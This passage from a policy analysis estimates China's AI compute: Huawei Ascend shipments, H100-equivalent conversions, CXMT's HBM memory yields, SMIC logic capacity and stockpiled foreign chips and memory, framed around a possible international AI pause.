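Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them the older 910B, which has one logic die instead of the 910C's two. They forecast 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. The market researcher IDC later counted about 812,000, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market*, and Epoch AI estimates 800,000. These figures aren't fully independent, because analysts read each other's work, but the 2025 total is the firmest number available, since IDC made its count after the year ended and came within 1% of the forecast.

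It is also four times what the US government expected. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Patel and colleagues rejected a reported figure of the same size as far too low. Kessler was speaking about production capacity, so he may have left out the logic dies that Huawei had already obtained from TSMC. An official who relied on his figure would still have badly underestimated how much compute a country outside a pause could have.

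Production figures can also be confusing because some count dies and others count finished processors. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to produce about 600,000 910Cs and up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend line in 2026, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). The Wall Street Journal later reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend units in 2026. The 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 two-die processors, or 640,000 if 20% fail during packaging, as Epoch AI assumes. Either Huawei's plans more than doubled between the two reports, or the reports came from people with different views of the company.

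Bloomberg's sources also described 600,000 910Cs as roughly double the output of 2025, which implies about 300,000 that year. That is less than half of the SemiAnalysis figure, and nobody has explained the difference. City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026) quotes Huawei as saying it had deployed more than 1,000 910C "super-nodes". At 384 processors each, these would contain at least 384,000 910Cs by September 2026, which is consistent with either estimate of 2025 output.

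Dies can also sit in storage. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and nearly half a million 910Bs, but expected Huawei to finish only 805,000 processors because it lacked the memory for more. An accurate estimate based on wafers would then be almost twice as high as an accurate one based on shipments.

Forecasts for 2026 varied even more, because they depended on how Huawei would deal with its memory shortage. Patel and colleagues predicted that without more foreign HBM, Huawei could not make even a million Ascends in 2026 and its output would fall. They had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models, but Huawei used it in the 950PR and planned to make 750,000 of those processors. The forecast may therefore have been wrong about the number of processors even if it was right about HBM.

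The latest count of actual shipments, from IDC, put Huawei's shipments at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from a little over 300,000 a year earlier (Baptista and Pan, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*).

| Year | Source | Ascend figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Patel and colleagues | 507,000 | Processors shipped, mostly 910Bs |
| 2025 | Kessler | At most 200,000 | Production capacity, before the fact |
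| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | Processors shipped, forecast in September |
| 2025 | IDC, via Khaleej Times | 812,000 | Processors shipped, counted afterwards |
| 2026 | Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | Up to 1.6 million | Dies, as a plan |
| 2026 | Wall Street Journal, via Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Processors Huawei expected to ship |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million | Processors produced, median of a model |
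| First half of 2026 | IDC, via Baptista and Pan | 572,000 | Processors shipped, counted afterwards |

### Will Huawei reach 1.5 million?

To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 processors in the second half, 62% more than in the first. That increase is plausible because Huawei only sent out samples of the 950PR in January and planned full-scale shipments for the second half.

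IDC's forecast implies a somewhat lower 2026 total for Huawei. Chinese vendors' 1.65 million cards made up 41% of the 2025 market, so the whole market was about 4 million. IDC expects it to grow 19% in 2026, to about 4.8 million, which leaves 2.8 million for the second half. If Huawei kept its first-half share of 28%, it would ship about 790,000 of those and finish the year near 1.36 million. To reach 1.5 million, it would need a third of the second-half market.

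Huawei's revenue forecast gives a similar estimate. Based on orders it had already received, Huawei expected $12 billion from AI processors in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025. Dividing the 2025 revenue by IDC's 812,000 processors gives about $9,200 each, and at that price $12 billion would buy 1.3 million. The average price has probably changed, but it's unclear in which direction. The 950PR has cheaper memory than the 910C, but strong demand reportedly pushed its price up by about 20%.

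Epoch AI's estimate is weakest for the 950DT, of which it counts 320,000 in 2026. If the training systems started shipping in volume only around the turn of the year, many of these processors would count toward 2027. Without them, the 2026 total would be 1.18 million processors. A range of 1.2 to 1.5 million seems reasonable, with Epoch AI's figure near the top.

IDC's numbers also warrant some caution. They show Nvidia still ahead of Huawei in China, with 678,000 chips in the first half. But ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reports Xu's claim, based on Huawei's own data, that Ascend sales have overtaken Nvidia's there, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang has said that its share in China has dropped to zero. IDC did not specify which Nvidia products it had counted, or whether they included smuggled ones. If they include cheap cards for light work, the totals for Chinese companies might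 too, and a unit in IDC's data could provide much less compute than a top-end Ascend.

### From processors to H100-equivalents

In its conversion, Epoch AI compares chips by their peak 8-bit speed where it can, which for the H100 is 1,979 teraflops (thousandths of a petaflop). It has to compare the 910C at 16 bits, where the H100's peak is 989 teraflops.

| Processor | Units in 2026 | Speed relative to an H100 | H100-equivalents |
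|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 1,000 / 1,979 = 0.51 | 379,000 |
| 950DT | 320,000 | 1,000 / 1,979 = 0.51 | 162,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 781 / 989 = 0.79 | 340,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | 0.59 on average | about 880,000 |

The figure of 750,000 950PRs is Huawei's reported target. The other two unit counts are Epoch AI's estimates of what Huawei could build with the HBM it had, since each chip accepts only certain kinds of HBM. If all the 950DTs were delayed until 2027, the total would fall to about 720,000 H100-equivalents.

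On this measure, the older 910C counts for 50% more than its successor, the 950. It has about 1,330 mm² of logic compared with the 950's 800 mm², and the two chips do almost the same work per square millimeter.

Because the newer chips are slower, unit counts exaggerate Huawei's recent growth. If a 910B provides about half the compute of a 910C, or 0.39 of an H100, then the 2025 shipments that Patel and colleagues forecast equal about 576,000 H100s. From 2025 to 2026, Huawei's output would rise by 86% in processors but only 53% in compute. The 507,000 Ascend chips from 2024 add about 200,000 H100-equivalents, bringing Huawei's three-year total to around 1.65 million if Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 holds. SMIC did not make all of the dies for these chips, since many in the first two years came from TSMC.

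Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, mainly from its Blackwell Ultra and Rubin generations. They average 3.9 H100-equivalents each, for a total of 23 million. Nvidia will make about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each will be nearly seven times as fast on average, so it will produce about 26 times as much compute. Huawei's output will therefore be 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei.

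The disputes over Huawei's production don't much affect the comparison with Nvidia. If Huawei shipped 1.2 million processors instead of 1.5 million, its share would drop from just under 4% to about 3%. The disputes matter more for the size of the training run China could carry out, which depends on the absolute number of chips.

### What peak speed leaves out

Epoch AI counts the 910C as 0.79 of an H100, comparing both chips at 16-bit precision. But training with 8-bit numbers can double an H100's speed, and the 910C has no 8-bit floating-point mode, so it is worth only about 0.39 of an H100 running at 8 bits. Counting all 430,000 of the 910Cs at that rate reduces Huawei's 2026 total from 880,000 to about 710,000 H100 equivalents.

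The choice of precision also explains why some sources rate the 950PR higher than Epoch AI's figure of 0.5. Tom's Hardware, for example, places it between Nvidia's H100 and H200. The 950PR reaches 2 petaflops with 4-bit numbers, about the same as an H100 with 8-bit numbers. That comparison could be fair for a company that runs models at 4 bits and finds the answers good enough, but it's less useful for training, which usually needs more precision.

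The 1.5 million Ascends in Epoch AI's count have as much total memory bandwidth as about 1.15 million H100s, which have 3.35 terabytes per second each. In arithmetic speed, they are equivalent to 880,000 H100s. The 950PRs make up half of the Ascends but have less than a third of the total bandwidth.

Huawei's 950DT counts as half an H100, but it can also do better in actual use than that rating suggests. DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies, released the code it uses to run its models on the 950DT, along with speed figures. UDN reports that Chinese journalists compared these figures with Nvidia's published tests and found the 950DT slightly faster than the H200 and 30–40% as fast as Nvidia's newer B200. The result is believable because decode, the stage when a model generates its output, depends heavily on memory bandwidth, and the 950DT has half as much as a B200. But the tests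 were run by different companies under different conditions, and running a model is easier to spread over many chips than training one.

Epoch AI suspects that real performance falls further below the peak on Huawei's chips than on Nvidia's, because Huawei's software is far less mature. Networking may make up part of the difference. Huawei connects far more processors into one fast system than Nvidia does, and Epoch AI considers networking arguably Huawei's most competitive area. A larger system helps much more when the software keeps most communication between neighboring chips than when data has to cross the whole system.

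In assessing a pause, it may be safer to separately count the chips that Huawei intends for training. The 950PR supplies 43% of the estimated H100-equivalents for 2026, but its low bandwidth makes it poorly suited to training. The 910Cs and 950DTs together supply about 500,000 H100-equivalents. China could still use the 950PRs to run models, which would free its better chips for a large training run.

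### The other Chinese designers

Huawei shipped only about half of the AI processors that Chinese companies sold in 2025. IDC's shipment figures are the best available for the rest. Where press reports give only IDC's market share percentages, the table converts them into units, so those entries are approximate.

| Designer | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 812,000 | 572,000 |
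| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 140,000 |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 100,000 |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 80,000 |
| Hygon | 83,000 | 60,000 |
| MetaX | 66,000 | – |
| Iluvatar CoreX | 50,000 | – |

In the first half of 2026, Cambricon shipped nearly as many processors as in all of 2025, while T-Head's pace stayed about the same. Companies other than Huawei and Nvidia shipped about 758,000 processors in China in that period. Some of these were AMD's, but AMD had only 4% of the market in 2025, so the smaller Chinese designers together are still shipping at least roughly as many as Huawei.

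Moore Threads has published its revenue but not its processor volumes. Its revenue was 1.736 billion yuan, or $257 million, in the first half of 2026, according to Global Times' *China's 'Nvidia alternative' Moore Threads posts 147.42% growth in H1 revenue* (2026). At Huawei's average of $9,200 per processor, that would be about 28,000 processors. Some of the revenue probably comes from other products, so the company hardly affects the national total. MetaX is larger. It says its C600, which went into mass production in May 2026, is made with an entirely domestic process. If that's true, pause members could not stop production of the C600 by cutting off foreign foundries.

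Other analysts give Huawei a larger lead. DIGITIMES's *Government policies drive China's chip autonomy* forecasts 2.123 million "high-end" accelerators from Chinese vendors in 2026, up 136% from 2025, with more than half from Huawei. That growth rate implies about 900,000 in 2025, whereas IDC counted 1.65 million. DIGITIMES evidently either excludes nearly half of the processors in IDC's count as too weak or uses a very different source. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) cites a TrendForce forecast of shares of the AI server market, with 56% going to Chinese chip suppliers such as Huawei and Cambricon, 23% to chips that internet companies design for themselves, and 21% to foreign suppliers.

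Converting processor counts into compute takes some guesswork. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for 80% of China's domestic AI compute, so the other Chinese chipmakers add a quarter as much as Huawei produces. If they ship as many processors as Huawei, their processors must average a quarter of an Ascend's speed, or about 0.15 of an H100's. That is plausible if IDC's count includes many small cards for running models, but it seems low for the companies' best chips. If their processors averaged half of an Ascend's speed, they would add 50% to Huawei's compute.

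Applying these assumptions to Epoch AI's figure of 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei gives a national total of 1.1 to 1.3 million for 2026. If Huawei's 950DTs arrive too late to count, the low end drops to about 900,000. China's output would then be 4–6% of Nvidia's, and a smaller share of the world's, because Google and other companies in likely member countries also design AI chips.

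## Why does memory limit production, and how fast is that limit rising?

Chinese factories can supply HBM for only about 240,000 of the 1.5 million processors that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Another 510,000 use foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled. The remaining 750,000 are 950PRs, which probably contain no HBM. Once the foreign stock runs out, Huawei's output of training processors will depend mainly on ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), China's largest maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones.

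CXMT cannot yet turn many of its wafers into HBM, despite its size and profits. It has three factories that can each process about 100,000 wafers a month, and Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026) puts its net profit for the first nine months of the year at 132 billion yuan, or nearly $20 billion.

### How factories build an HBM stack

An HBM stack has eight or more DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes signals between the stack and the processor. Thousands of copper-filled holes, called through-silicon vias, run through the dies and connect them. The vias are 3 to 5 micrometers wide and less than 100 micrometers deep (Zakaria, 2025, *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?*).

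The factory etches and fills the vias while the dies are still part of a wafer, then tests each die. A finished wafer is nearly a millimeter thick, so the factory glues it to a carrier and grinds the back until about 50 micrometers remain. It then cuts out the good dies and stacks them. According to ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'*, CXMT tacks the dies together one at a time with heat, then heats the whole stack to complete the joints. Liquid epoxy then fills the gaps and hardens.

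Each layer is another chance to ruin the stack. If a layer survives the process with probability s, a stack of n layers works with probability

Y = s<sup>n</sup>

For 70% of eight-layer stacks to work, each layer must have a 95.6% chance of working. At that rate, only 59% of twelve-layer stacks would work, and 49% of sixteen-layer ones. One failed layer also wastes all the good dies in the stack.

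The factory therefore tests the dies before stacking them. If only 35% of the dies worked and the factory stacked them untested, about one eight-layer stack in 4,400 would have no bad dies. Testing prevents most of that loss, but some faults appear only after grinding or heating. If 2% of the dies that passed were bad, they would spoil 15% of the stacks.

Huawei is working on a design that would give up much of this protection. According to *Превосходство над Nvidia Blackwell?* (2026), a Russian article on the program of a 2027 chip conference, the design bonds five whole wafers together before cutting them, so nobody can pick out the good dies first. At a 35% die yield, only 0.5% of stacks would have five good layers, compared with 59% at a 90% yield. Spare circuits could make some faulty stacks usable, but the design would still need much better wafers than CXMT seems to have.

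In return, Huawei would get a much wider connection, with 4,096 data wires per stack. That is four times as many as HBM3E, the generation in many of today's leading AI chips. For a stack to move a terabyte per second, each wire would have to carry only about 2 gigabits per second instead of 8. That could help Huawei, whose memory is slower than its rivals'.

### What CXMT and XMC find hard

*China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, models CXMT's yields for eight-layer HBM3, the generation before HBM3E. The model assumes that 35% of the DRAM dies pass their test and 70% of the stacks built from those dies work, which gives an overall yield of about 25%.

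They call stacking CXMT's major obstacle, but in their own model the larger loss occurs before stacking. If every stack worked, output would rise by 43%. If the die yield instead rose from 35% to 85%, the bottom of the range they give for a mature process of this generation, output would rise by 143%. HBM dies are larger than ordinary DRAM dies and must meet stricter standards, so CXMT's success with ordinary DRAM carries over only partly. Most stacking problems are mechanical: thin dies crack, warp when heated or bond badly. These problems get worse with twelve layers, and even established manufacturers still struggle with them.

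Sources disagree about whether the vias are a bottleneck. Zakaria doesn't think they are, because a Chinese etching machine can reportedly make holes as narrow as 1 micrometer and several hundred micrometers deep, which is more than HBM needs. DonanımHaber's *Çin'in HBM rakibi çuvalladı*, a secondhand Turkish report, lists via formation among CXMT's main problems and says each die has about 3,000 vias. Both could be right, because a machine that can etch one good hole may not be able to etch 3,000 on every die. At 3,000 vias per die, a failure rate of one in 10,000 would ruin 26% of dies that had no spare vias.

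Epoch AI also counts HBM from Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), a specialty foundry, assuming that it makes a tenth as much as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei. XMC has been building a line for 3,000 wafers a month since early 2024, but Tom's Hardware found no confirmed production. The company mainly makes flash memory and microcontrollers and bonds wafers for customers, so it might need another company to supply the DRAM. Leaving XMC out would reduce the estimate of Huawei's Chinese-made HBM in 2026 by about 12%.

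### From memory wafers to processors

The 96 GB version of the 950DT has four stacks of 24 GB. Each stack has eight dies, and each die holds 24 gigabits, or 3 GB. A processor therefore needs 32 good memory dies, compared with two good logic dies.

The table follows one memory wafer through production. The two memory yields come from Wang and colleagues, and the packaging yield is the one Epoch AI uses for earlier Ascend chips. Neither source gives a die size, so 150 mm² is a guess at the area of a 24-gigabit die made on CXMT's process.

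| Step | Assumption | Number per memory wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Dies printed | 150 mm² each | 417 |
| Dies that pass the test | 35% | 146 |
| Stacks assembled | Eight dies each | 18 |
| Working stacks | 70% | 13 |
| Sets of memory for a 950DT | Four stacks each | 3.2 |
| Finished 950DTs | 80% survive packaging | 2.6 |

At the middle yield in the earlier SMIC calculation, one logic wafer supplies dies for 25 processors, while one HBM wafer supplies stacks for only about three. China therefore needs nearly eight HBM wafers for each wafer of Ascend logic. The 144 GB version of the 950DT, with twelve-layer stacks, would need about 14 per logic wafer.

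Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT was using about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. They expect 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, 55,000 a year later and 100,000 at the end of 2028. The supply for 2026 is less than twelve times 30,000 because CXMT would reach that rate only in December. Epoch AI allows five months between starting a memory wafer and finishing the processor, so processors finished in 2026 use wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If the HBM line grew from zero at the start of 2025, and grew steadily between the year-end estimates, that makes about 106,000 wafers.

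Epoch AI assigns Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM and all of XMC's. At those shares, the 106,000 wafers supply enough HBM for about 230,000 finished 950DTs, close to Epoch AI's 240,000. The match is partly luck, since a different die size would have changed the result, but it shows that the published inputs are consistent with each other. At about half an H100 each, Epoch AI's 240,000 processors provide roughly 120,000 H100-equivalents.

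In an older forecast, from September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of the older 910Cs. If these are 16 GB stacks like the ones in the 910C, they total 32 million gigabytes, almost exactly what the 106,000 wafers would yield. But both estimates come from SemiAnalysis, so a mistake about CXMT's plans would affect both.

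Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese HBM. On its figures, Huawei would mostly be making Ascend 960s by then, and the total corresponds to about a million 960DTs with 288 GB each. To supply them, CXMT would have to start about 726,000 HBM wafers in the relevant twelve months, nearly seven times as many as for 2026, and, with the same die size, about 52% of the printed memory would have to end up in working stacks, twice the current share. If the yield stayed near 25%, Huawei would make fewer than half a million H100-equivalents with that many wafers.

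### Is CXMT on schedule?

Chinese volume production of HBM appears to be late. In August 2024, Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT begins mass-producing HBM2 memory well ahead of schedule* relayed a report that CXMT had started mass-producing HBM2, two generations before HBM3. But on November 25, 2026, Tom's Hardware wrote that no Chinese company could yet produce HBM in volume.

CXMT had planned to bring HBM3 to market in the first half of 2026. In April, ZDNet Korea reported that CXMT's orders for HBM materials and parts were still only large enough for samples, and an industry source thought mass production unlikely that year. This is a serious problem for the 2026 estimate, because wafers started after July would arrive too late to count, and CXMT could hardly have gone from samples in April to starting 106,000 wafers by the end of July.

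Wang and colleagues suggest that CXMT may skip HBM3 and concentrate on HBM3E, which customers will want in 2027. Skipping HBM3 would make the missed date less of a failure, but it wouldn't add any memory in 2026. In August, The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described small-scale production of HBM3E. Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* calls this risk production, meaning that the factory runs wafers before fully qualifying the process. Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head were testing the memory and could use it in commercial products in 2027.

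According to The Standard's *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields*, two people familiar with the plans said in October that only 20–30% of CXMT's HBM3E was usable, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix, the Korean market leader. One of them said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's HBM3, and one expected limited production to begin within two months. The reported yield agrees well with the SemiAnalysis model, but "limited production" around the end of the year does not fit the model's 30,000 wafers a month.

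CXMT is also finishing an HBM packaging plant in Shanghai, with a planned capacity of about 30,000 "units" a month, according to Tom's Hardware. The plant could handle all the production SemiAnalysis expects if a unit is a wafer, but if it is a finished stack, the plant could package enough memory for only about 72,000 950DTs a year.

Wang and colleagues found that the prospectus for CXMT's July 2026 stock market listing doesn't mention HBM at all. This may not mean that CXMT has no HBM plans, because it has good reason not to advertise a product that the US government wants to keep out of Chinese hands. But CXMT also has little commercial reason to make HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM, and in the current shortage those bits sell at a higher profit. The state funds that own over 30% of the company may want it to make HBM anyway, and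 Wang and colleagues already assume that government pressure will push CXMT toward HBM.

Huawei's two proprietary memories, HiBL 1.0 for the 950PR and HiZQ 2.0 for the 950DT, have no named manufacturer. The 950DT runs in Huawei's cloud, so someone made its memory. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to make a custom part at some point, and it may already be doing so without the part appearing in reports about standard HBM3. Huawei could also be using foreign stacks. The forecasts would look much better if CXMT were the supplier, but there isn't enough public evidence to tell.

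The table's delayed case shows the effect of CXMT reaching each year's wafer count and yield one year late. The on-schedule figures for 2026 and 2028 are Epoch AI's. The 2027 figure is an interpolation that assumes a yield halfway between those of 2026 and 2028 and uses the larger memory configurations.

| Year | HBM wafers behind that year's processors, on schedule | H100-equivalents, on schedule | H100-equivalents, one year late |
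|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 106,000 | 120,000 | 10,000 |
| 2027 | 385,000 | 400,000 | 120,000 |
| 2028 | 726,000 | 1,000,000 | 400,000 |
| Total | 1,217,000 | about 1.5 million | about 0.5 million |

A one-year delay cuts the three-year total by about two-thirds, because output grows so quickly that most of it comes in the last year. The evidence from 2026 fits the delayed column better, unless CXMT has been secretly making custom memory for Huawei in volume. An analyst who used the on-schedule figures to plan a pause starting in 2028 would probably overestimate how many new training processors China could make with its own memory, which is an error on the safe side for the members.

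### Doing without HBM

Huawei has partly avoided the shortage with the 950PR, which Epoch AI believes uses LPDDR-like memory. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory modules sit too far from the logic dies for HBM, which needs thousands of very short wires. When 950PR production began, CXMT was also making plenty of LPDDR but hardly any HBM. However, Huawei markets the memory as HBM, and Tom's Hardware describes a card based on the 950PR as having 112 GB of HBM. The bandwidth supports Epoch AI's view, since 1.6 terabytes per second is very low for 128 GB of modern HBM.

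A 950PR takes about 80 milliseconds to read 128 GB from memory, compared with 32 milliseconds for a 950DT, so it would be up to two and a half times slower at generating text.

For work that does more arithmetic on each byte, the loss may be small. At peak 8-bit speed, a 950PR does about 625 operations for every byte it can read, and an H100 does about 590. The 950PR is only half as fast, but it has about as much memory bandwidth relative to its speed. Leaving all 950PRs out of a count of training chips may therefore be too strict.

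China can make LPDDR in very large quantities. If an LPDDR wafer holds three times the bits of an HBM wafer, the memory for 750,000 950PRs takes about 11,000 wafers a month, less than 4% of CXMT's capacity. If the government turned all of SMIC's advanced lines over to the 950PR, Huawei could make 4.8 million processors a year, worth about 2.4 million H100-equivalents. This assumes that the lines process only 20,000 wafers a month, at the middle yield and with 80% surviving packaging. The memory for those processors would take less than a quarter of CXMT's wafers.

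Nobody has announced such a plan. It would leave Chinese phone makers without domestic processors, and Huawei's published specifications through 2029 show a return to faster memory. Still, the HBM shortage limits China's output of high-bandwidth processors much more than its total computing capacity. If China were outside a pause, its government might decide that slow memory was good enough.

### Chinese memory in 2030

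Most of the growth in Chinese HBM should come after 2028. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT's total capacity to reach 500,000 wafers a month by the end of that year. Morgan Stanley estimates the same figure for 2028, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Patel and colleagues had not expected 490,000 until 2030, so ordinary DRAM capacity is now forecast to arrive about two years earlier, while HBM is forecast to arrive later.

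If CXMT then tripled its current capacity by 2030 and used over 30% of it for HBM, it could have about ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Epoch AI considers this reasonable. In its more optimistic case, all Chinese companies together start 2 million DRAM wafers a month at the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 600,000 HBM wafers a month, more than CXMT's entire forecast capacity for 2028. In this case, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030.

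Much of that increase comes from Epoch AI's assumption that Huawei will make only the Ascend 980 in 2030. Epoch AI assumes the chip will have 384 GB of memory and about four times an H100's speed, which is three times as much arithmetic per gigabyte as a 960DT. At the 960DT's ratio, the same memory would support only 4 to 6 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's newer roadmap provisionally lists the 980 as 10% slower than Epoch AI assumed, which reduces the range to about 11 to 16 million.

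If HBM wafers increased tenfold rather than the optimistic eighteenfold, the result would be about 6 to 10 million. Another year's delay would lower it further. Epoch AI calls the calculation a rough scenario, and 12 to 18 million seems close to the most that Chinese memory could support in 2030.

### Is SMIC the tighter limit?

Liang and Li emphasize logic, describing SMIC's 7 nm-class capacity as a constraint "more immediate than design capability". They are comparing it with Chinese companies' ability to design chips, so memory could still be scarcer. Epoch AI also allows that logic or packaging could limit production before memory does, in which case its memory-based figures would be upper limits.

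Prices suggest that memory is scarcer for now. The Standard's *China's AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* reports that the 950DT's price rose 20–50% in two months, to over 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) per card. Its sources blamed HBM, which costs Chinese buyers several times what buyers elsewhere pay. Stan (2026), in *HBM smuggling*, cites a report that Huawei has told some clients to find their own HBM. According to Patel and colleagues, China asked Washington for looser controls on HBM in their 2025 negotiations, but not for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

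The 950PR's price also rose about 30% during 2026, which fits less well with an HBM shortage because the chip probably has no HBM. A sharp rise in ordinary DRAM prices could explain the increase, but so could a shortage of logic dies or strong demand.

As a better test, the table estimates how many SMIC wafers Huawei would need each month to use all the memory in Epoch AI's projections. For 2026, it includes all the Ascend 950s, even those with LPDDR or smuggled HBM, but leaves out the 910Cs because Huawei already had many of their dies in storage. The middle and low yields correspond to 70% and 50% of phone dies working, and 80% of processors survive packaging. Later processors have the same computing performance per unit of area as the 950, except the 980, which has 20% more because SMIC's N+4 process is denser.

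| Year | Processors | SMIC wafers a month, middle yield | SMIC wafers a month, low yield | SMIC's advanced capacity (wafers a month) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.07 million Ascend 950s | 4,500 | 12,000 | 20,000–60,000 |
| 2028 | 1 million Ascend 960DTs | 8,000 | 22,000 | About 100,000, if growth continues |
| 2030 | 3–4.5 million Ascend 980s | 80,000–125,000 | 220,000–330,000 | About 140,000, if growth continues |

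In 2026, logic could be the tighter limit only if SMIC's yield and volume are both low. At the low yield, 40 million phone chips would take nearly 15,000 wafers a month and the 950s another 12,000, so SMIC couldn't supply both from 20,000 wafers a month. Nobody outside SMIC can rule this out. The government could solve much of the problem by giving phones fewer wafers, but it has no similar reserve of HBM. In 2028, even the projected million 960DTs would need less than a tenth of SMIC's expected capacity at the middle yield.

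By 2030, the supply of logic wafers could limit production more than memory does. If Chinese memory makers achieved Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would need most of SMIC's advanced wafers even at the middle yield, while fourteen other AI chip designers and the phone makers competed for the rest. SMIC would have to grow faster than it has so far, or Huawei would have to leave some of the memory unused. If HBM wafer production increased only tenfold, Huawei would need about half as many logic wafers, and the memory and logic limits would be fairly close.

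Huawei could also choose to reach SMIC's limit sooner by designing a processor with more logic and the same amount of HBM. Each stack would support more arithmetic, but with less bandwidth per operation. Nvidia is considering less memory for its Rubin Ultra processor because of the global shortage. If Chinese companies found that such a chip worked well enough for their training programs, faster growth at SMIC would add to China's compute even while HBM stayed scarce.

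## How much foreign hardware does China hold, and how long would it last?

Some foreign hardware reached China as parts, which Huawei built into its own processors. The rest came as finished chips, mostly from Nvidia. The parts have nearly run out, and the Ascend totals already include their compute. The finished chips are a separate stock, equal to roughly a year of China's own production, and would keep running through a pause.

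### Dies from TSMC, memory from Samsung

In 2024, Huawei got around US export controls by buying about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC through Sophgo, which Epoch AI describes as a shell company. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies, which can be used in either the 910B, which takes one, or the 910C, which takes two. The two estimates are roughly consistent. At about 80 dies per wafer, 2.9 million dies require at least 36,000 wafers, so Huawei paid at most $14,000 per wafer, a plausible price for 7 nm.

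Much of the memory arrived just before US export controls took full effect. The US government announced the controls on HBM on December 2, 2024, and required full compliance by December 31. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China between those dates. Patel and colleagues put Samsung's direct sales to China at 11.4 million stacks, and other suppliers and routes raised the total to about 13 million. Samsung was willing to sell because it had won little business from Western AI chip designers.

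Epoch AI estimates how much of this memory was left at the start of 2026 by subtracting what Huawei's production must have used. The table uses Epoch's assumptions, including that 20% of processors are lost during packaging.

| Step | HBM stacks (16 GB each) |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms' purchases before the controls | 13.0 million |
| Huawei's share, at 80% | 10.4 million |
| Used in 300,000 910Bs, with four stacks each | −1.5 million |
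| Used in 610,000 910Cs, with eight stacks each | −6.1 million |
| Left if Huawei had no other supply | 2.8 million |
| Saved by using smuggled HBM in 2025 | +1.5 million |
| Available for 2026 | 4.3 million |

The foreign HBM in the last row is enough for 430,000 910Cs, the number Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, so Epoch AI expects the memory to run out that year. This estimate comes from a model, and nobody outside Huawei has seen the stockpile. Patel and colleagues had expected it to run out by the end of 2025.

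A teardown of the 910C found TSMC logic dies and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. A few opened chips can't show what share of production used foreign parts, but the number of dies suggests that most did. The Ascends that Patel and colleagues counted for 2024 and 2025 would have needed about 2.5 million dies, allowing for the same packaging losses. If nearly all of those came from TSMC, Huawei had around 400,000 left at the start of 2026, which fits their forecast that the supply would run out by about the middle of the year. Memory is the tighter limit, so losing the TSMC supply should not reduce output much.

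The smuggled HBM is the least certain entry in the table. Two Samsung distributors, CoAsia and Faraday, allegedly shipped non-functional chips to China with working HBM attached. To estimate the volume, Epoch AI treats unusual jumps in their revenue as smuggling income and divides that income by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price, the 1.5 million stacks cost Huawei about $360 million. By September 2025, Patel and colleagues thought this scheme had stopped, but Epoch AI assumes that enough HBM still arrived in 2026 for 80,000 Ascend 950DTs. It calls its estimate highly speculative.

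If a pause began in 2027 or later, the foreign parts would already be inside finished Ascend chips. Counting them again as a stockpile would overstate China's compute by up to 340,000 H100-equivalents, the total compute of the 910Cs in Epoch AI's 2026 estimate.

### Nvidia chips in China

Nvidia released the A100 for the global market in 2020, and Chinese companies could buy it legally until the US export controls of October 2022. Nvidia then designed chips for China that complied with the rules at the time. The first were the A800 and H800, which had slower connections between chips but nearly the same arithmetic speed. The US government banned those in October 2023. The H20 followed, with only about 15% of the H200's arithmetic speed but plenty of memory bandwidth. Sales of the H20 ended in April 2025.

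The table's figures for legal purchases come from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which relies largely on Epoch AI's sales data. The smuggling figures come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Hardware | Units | H100-equivalents | Source and range |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 | ChinaTalk; the least certain legal count |
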